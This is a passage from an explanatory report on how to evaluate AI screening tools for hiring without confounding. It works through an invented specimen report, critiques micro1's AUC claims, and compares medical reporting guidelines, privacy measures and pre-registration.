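6. Print the counts for each group, with the raw gap and the within-group gap. Counts let readers redo the arithmetic and notice groups that have nobody to compare. Separate results also expose uneven performance. Sood's simplest language-model method had an F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed candidates and wrong picks) of 0.84 for one job and 0 for another.

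7. Account for everyone, from the first applicant to the last recorded outcome. The invented tool seemed to favour weaker candidates only when the firm had no results for the people it did not invite.

8. Work out how strong an unrecorded advantage would have to be to explain the result, and set that beside the strength of a recorded one. The threshold means little on its own.

9. Add a placebo check, using an outcome that the hidden advantage would affect and the tool would not. State how large an error the check could have missed, because a small study will pass almost any test of this kind.

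10. Word the claim to fit the design.

| Design | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| Follow-up without background facts | People with higher scores did better. |
| Follow-up with background facts | The score improved predictions made from X and Y. |
| Retest on matched cases | The score still separated cases that were alike on X and Y. |
| Adjusted comparison of use and non-use | After adjustment for X and Y, outcomes were better where people used the tool. |
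| Randomised trial | Using the tool instead of Z improved outcomes. |

Even the wording for a trial credits the use of the tool, not the score itself.

### A specimen report

This example applies the whole procedure to the firm with 1,000 applicants. The firm has checked 300 of its referral records, and its placebo outcome is whether the applicant got a reply within a day. Bracketed ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

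| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the recommendation add to what the firm already knew? |
| Outcome | Passing an interview; interviewers did not know the recommendation |
| Known before scoring | Referral |
| Not recorded | Family income, coaching, experience in the trade |
| Assumed causes | Referral affects both the recommendation and passing; nothing else affects both |
| Record check | No mistakes in 300 records; undetected errors could add about 1 point to the gap |
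| People | 1,000 applied, 1,000 scored, 1,000 interviewed, none lost |
| AUC | Referral 0.70; recommendation 0.62; both 0.72 |
| Added value | 0.011 (−0.003 to 0.024) |
| Raw gap | 245 of 500 against 130 of 500: 23 points (17 to 29) |
| Gap among referred applicants | 200 of 320 against 46 of 80: 5 points (−7 to 17) |
| Gap among unreferred applicants | 45 of 180 against 84 of 420: 5 points (−2 to 12) |
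| Adjusted gap | 5 points (−1 to 11) |
| Hidden advantage | One that explained 4.8% of the remaining variation in both recommendations and passing could reduce the gap to zero; referral explains 24% and 12% |
| Placebo check | Quick replies: raw gap 19 points; adjusted gap 0 (−6 to 6) |
| Sentence permitted | "Recommended applicants passed 5 points more often than others with the same referral status, but the true difference could be zero." |
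| Sentence forbidden | "Our tool nearly doubles your interview pass rate." |

Although 49% is nearly twice 26%, the forbidden sentence wrongly attributes a difference between two groups of people to the tool.

The intervals matter as much as the gaps. The raw gap is far from zero, but both within-group gaps and the gain in AUC could be zero or slightly negative. In this invented case the tool does have a 5-point signal, but the firm can't tell that from 1,000 interviews.

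The placebo check found no gap in quick replies, but this is weak evidence because the data would also fit a leftover gap of about 6 points. Referral raises the rate of quick replies by 40 points and the pass rate by 37.5, so a leftover difference in referrals of that size would add about 5.8 points to the pass rate, more than the tool's entire adjusted gap. A reader who saw only the zero would be far too confident.

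### A vendor's claim as a specimen

micro1's *Uncovering Candidate Potential with Multi-Modal AI Assessments* (2025) is a short summary of a comparison between two scores for 800 candidates. One was a résumé score from another company. The other was micro1's AI Match Score, which combines a structured interview, live problems, an assessment of soft skills and the résumé. micro1 used LinkedIn profiles to find out who got a job, and recruiters verified the results. The AI score had an AUC of 0.742 and the résumé score 0.641. micro1 concludes that employers should replace résumés with direct measures of ability.

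Chance is unlikely to explain the AI score's lead of 0.10 over the résumé score. micro1 gives no interval, but with 800 candidates the 95% range is very roughly 0.05 to 0.15. The two scores are also only weakly correlated (0.19). If both follow bell curves, a model using both would have an AUC of about 0.76, so the AI score seems to add about 0.12 to the AUC of this particular résumé score. A reader would still need more information before crediting the AI.

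Most importantly, an evaluation report should contain a fair comparison. Because the AI score uses résumé inputs, part of its 0.10 lead may come from micro1 reading résumés better than the other company does, rather than from the interview and the problems. The low correlation does not rule this out, since two companies can extract different information from the same résumé. micro1 could settle the matter by publishing the AUC of its score when calculated from the résumé inputs alone.

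An evaluation report should also cover background facts such as referrals, current employment and years of experience. The summary includes no figures for these, and no AUC for a prediction based on such facts alone.

Readers also need to know who the 800 were and how many of them got a job. micro1 gives neither, but it reports an average precision of 0.841 for the AI score and 0.735 for the résumé score. The average precision of a useless score is roughly the share of candidates who were hired. If we again assume bell curves, the published values imply that between 60% and 70% of the candidates found a job. Among the applicants whom Avery and colleagues followed for a year, 44% had a new job or role, so micro1's sample may consist of people who were already close to a placement. Everyone in the sample had also completed the AI assessment, whereas three quarters of the applicants invited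 to an AI interview in the trial of micro1's hiring process did not finish.

An evaluation report should also include who saw the scores, because showing them can affect who gets a job. Suppose the AI score were worthless, but recruiters showed employers the 400 candidates with the highest scores first, which raised their chance of a job from 50% to 75%. Then 300 of the top 400 and 200 of the other 400 would find work, and the score would have an AUC of 0.63. The summary doesn't make clear whether recruiters or employers knew the scores, or whether micro1 had tuned its score on these same candidates.

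Two smaller claims need counts. micro1 reports that its score identified nearly twice as many qualified candidates whom résumés would have missed, but that result depends on the cutoff it chose for each score. It also reports that people with strong résumés and weak AI scores rarely succeeded. If about two thirds of all candidates found jobs, that would be a striking contrast, and a percentage would show its size.

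The headline figure of "16% higher predictive accuracy" comes from dividing 0.742 by 0.641. Since guessing scores 0.5, one could equally compare the margins above 0.5, which are 0.242 and 0.141, and report a 72% lead. An employer cannot tell from either percentage how many more good hires to expect.

The published figures support a statement such as "Given one candidate who found a job and one who did not, our combined score ranked the first higher 74% of the time, and another company's résumé score did so 64% of the time."

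### What current guidelines require

Health researchers already use checklists for most of these designs. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets out what to report when building or testing a model that predicts a patient's diagnosis or future health. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides questions for judging whether such a study is biased. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) covers diagnostic tests. CONSORT-AI, published as *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (2020), covers randomised trials. The TARGET statement, published as *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial* (Cashin, Hansford and colleagues, 2025), covers observational studies that imitate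 a trial.

| Guideline | On confounding | On baselines |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | No item | Cite existing models; describe how any models were compared, "if relevant" |
| PROBAST+AI | No question | The assessor names a comparator model at the start |
| STARD-AI | No item, but authors report how they found participants and what clinical information readers had | Describe the method of any comparison |
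| CONSORT-AI | Random assignment; a table of each arm's characteristics; adjusted analyses marked as planned or exploratory | Describe what each arm received |
| TARGET | State and justify the assumptions about baseline confounding; test how far the result depends on them | Describe every strategy compared, including "usual care" |

Guidelines for prediction understandably don't require a theory of causes, because a forecast can be accurate whatever the reason. But their lack of a required baseline is a weakness. The researchers who built the hip-fracture model could have followed every item of TRIPOD+AI without reporting that hospital facts alone reached an AUC of 0.89. Adding one item would be enough to fix this. It would require authors to report how well the facts available before the model ran predict the outcome by themselves, and it would not have to mention causes.

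Some of the 18 evaluation questions from Moons and colleagues come closer. One is whether the inputs would be available when someone uses the model. Two others are whether the people who judged the outcome knew the inputs, and whether test data leaked into training. A reviewer would have to answer "no information" to the last two for micro1's summary. Medical studies can have similar gaps. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* (2026) used the older version of the tool because many studies had left out so much that the new one would mostly have measured poor reporting.

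Under the STARD-AI checklist, authors report how they identified patients, such as by symptoms or earlier tests, and describe the data's clinical and technical characteristics. Readers would then learn of any suspicion a doctor already had, and that one scanner served the emergency department, but not how much of the tool's accuracy came from recognising that scanner, because no item calls for that calculation.

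CONSORT-AI adds 14 items to the 2010 edition of the general checklist for trials, which the *CONSORT 2025 statement* has since replaced. It recommends that trial reports explain how the AI's output entered into decisions, which matters when recruiters may defer to a score. Trials of screening tools also need a second table that describes the people each arm selected, because the table of baseline characteristics covers everyone in each arm. In a trial at the invented firm, the baseline table would show that referred applicants were about equally common in both arms, but not that the tool then picked more of them than the lottery did.

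For studies of the effect of using a tool, TARGET is the closest match to the ten steps. Evaluators who follow it begin by describing the randomised trial they would have liked to run. A firm would have to write down who was eligible, the two rules for filling its 500 interview places, and when each applicant came under one rule or the other. Cashin and colleagues then call for the reasons for choosing each control variable, the groups' characteristics at the start, and the amount of missing data in every variable. They mention control outcomes and calculations of possible bias as further analyses that a report may include.

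Setting a fixed starting point for the count prevents a common mistake. *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions* (Hansford, McAuley and Cashin, 2025) cites a sample of 200 observational drug studies, 70% of which had at least one bias that the researchers introduced through the design. Counting only the people who finished an AI interview is a mistake of this type, because the count begins after less motivated people have left.

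TARGET does not cover studies that test only whether a score predicts an outcome. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (2026) warns against using TARGET to judge a study's quality, because a complete report can still describe a bad design.

### Cost and privacy

Hansford and colleagues expect the extra work to deter some researchers, and it would be a greater burden for a small employer. However, much of the procedure needs no new data. Eight counts describe the four groups in the specimen report, and a reader can use them to recalculate both kinds of gap, all three AUCs and the required strength of a hidden advantage. Expense is therefore not a good reason for a vendor to withhold these counts.

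The expensive parts are checking records and finding out what happened to people the organisation would normally turn away. A vendor with many clients can spread those costs among them, so a firm with a few dozen applicants a year should ask for the vendor's results instead of running its own study. Reporting in medical trials is fairly encouraging. According to *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* (2024), 65 trials of AI met a median of 90% of the CONSORT-AI requirements, although only 10 mentioned using the checklist. Trial reports often left out some items, including references to a study protocol.

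Some journals push for better reports. Lumbard (2025), in *Raising the bar for causal inference*, announced that *PLOS Medicine* asks for new target-trial studies to follow TARGET. Most screening tools outside medicine never appear in a journal, so buyers would have to demand better reports themselves, for instance by writing the ten steps into a purchasing contract.

Privacy is a harder objection, because the facts that matter most include income and personal connections, which an applicant may reasonably want to keep from an employer. An outside analyst could hold the data and return only the finished table, leaving out any group so small that a reader could identify someone in it. The average income of an applicant's postcode is easier to get, but it is only a rough proxy for the applicant's own income.

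Another option is to add errors to the answers at a known rate, a method survey researchers call *randomised response*. Each applicant privately draws a card from a pack in which one card in five is marked. Those with a marked card give the opposite of the true answer to a question such as whether their family's income is above a certain line. No single answer then reveals anything for certain, but the firm knows that 20% of the answers are wrong and can correct for this, as it could with its 80%-accurate referral record. If 40% of applicants are above the line, the firm needs nearly three times as many answers as it would if everyone answered truthfully to measure that share equally well. Applicants also have to trust the procedure enough to follow it.

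### Small groups

Splitting results by background soon produces groups too small to interpret. If the firm's 1,000 applicants came evenly from ten branches, the tool's 5-point gap in any one branch would have a margin of error of about 20 points. The raw gap has a margin of only 6 points, so an evaluator might be tempted to publish it without the split.

Using the raw gap to avoid the uncertainty of small groups would be a mistake. As Moons and colleagues point out, imprecision and bias are different faults, and the raw gap is precise but biased. It is better to calculate the gap within each of the ten branches and average the results, which brings the margin of error back to about 6 points and still compares like with like. The report should also print each branch's counts, because an average can conceal gaps that run in opposite directions, as it did for pymetrics, though nobody should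 draw conclusions from a single branch.

### Choosing the adjustment that flatters the tool

The objection that most worries statisticians is that an evaluator can follow every step, make choices that may each be defensible, and still choose the analysis that gives the result they want. For the same invented applicants, the gap was 23 points without adjustment, 17.8 with a faulty referral record, 5 with a correct one and −8.5 among those invited to interview. An evaluator with five recorded background facts can choose from 32 sets of controls, and must also decide which outcome to use and whom to leave out.

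The usual remedy is pre-registration, in which the evaluator publishes a dated plan before seeing any results so that readers can compare the report with it. For a screening tool, the plan should name the outcome, the background facts and how the firm will measure them, the groups, the score cut-off, the measure of hidden confounding and the placebo outcome. All four reporting checklists cover registration details or a protocol, but they mostly just require disclosure. Under TRIPOD+AI, for example, authors can comply by stating that they did not register the study or prepare a protocol.

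A registered plan can also be wrong. If a firm registers a plan to adjust for preparation calls, following it will remove part of the tool's effect from the estimate. Evaluators therefore need to be able to change their plans, as the PRAIM researchers did, provided that they explain the change and also report the original analysis.

Eisemann and colleagues also published several alternatives to their main analysis, which makes selective reporting harder. Adding age, screening round, breast density and supervision to the adjustment left the increase in cancer detection at 17.6%. Adjusting for each radiologist separately, instead of for the team that read the exam, gave 19.0%. The similar results are reassuring about the details of the adjustment, but they do not test the main assumption in the causal graph, because both alternatives rely on it.

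Registration is weakest in studies of old data, where vendors need it most. A company that already has last year's hiring results can try 32 sets of controls, register the one that gives the best result, and then present the analysis as if it had been planned in advance. It can also run five evaluations and publish only one. A buyer can prevent the first problem by insisting that the study use applicants who have not yet been interviewed. The vendor hands over its scores and its plan in a sealed file, the firm interviews the applicants without opening it, and someone with no stake in the sale matches the scores to the results. Preventing the second problem requires a public register in which the vendor enters every evaluation at the start, whether or not it later publishes the results.
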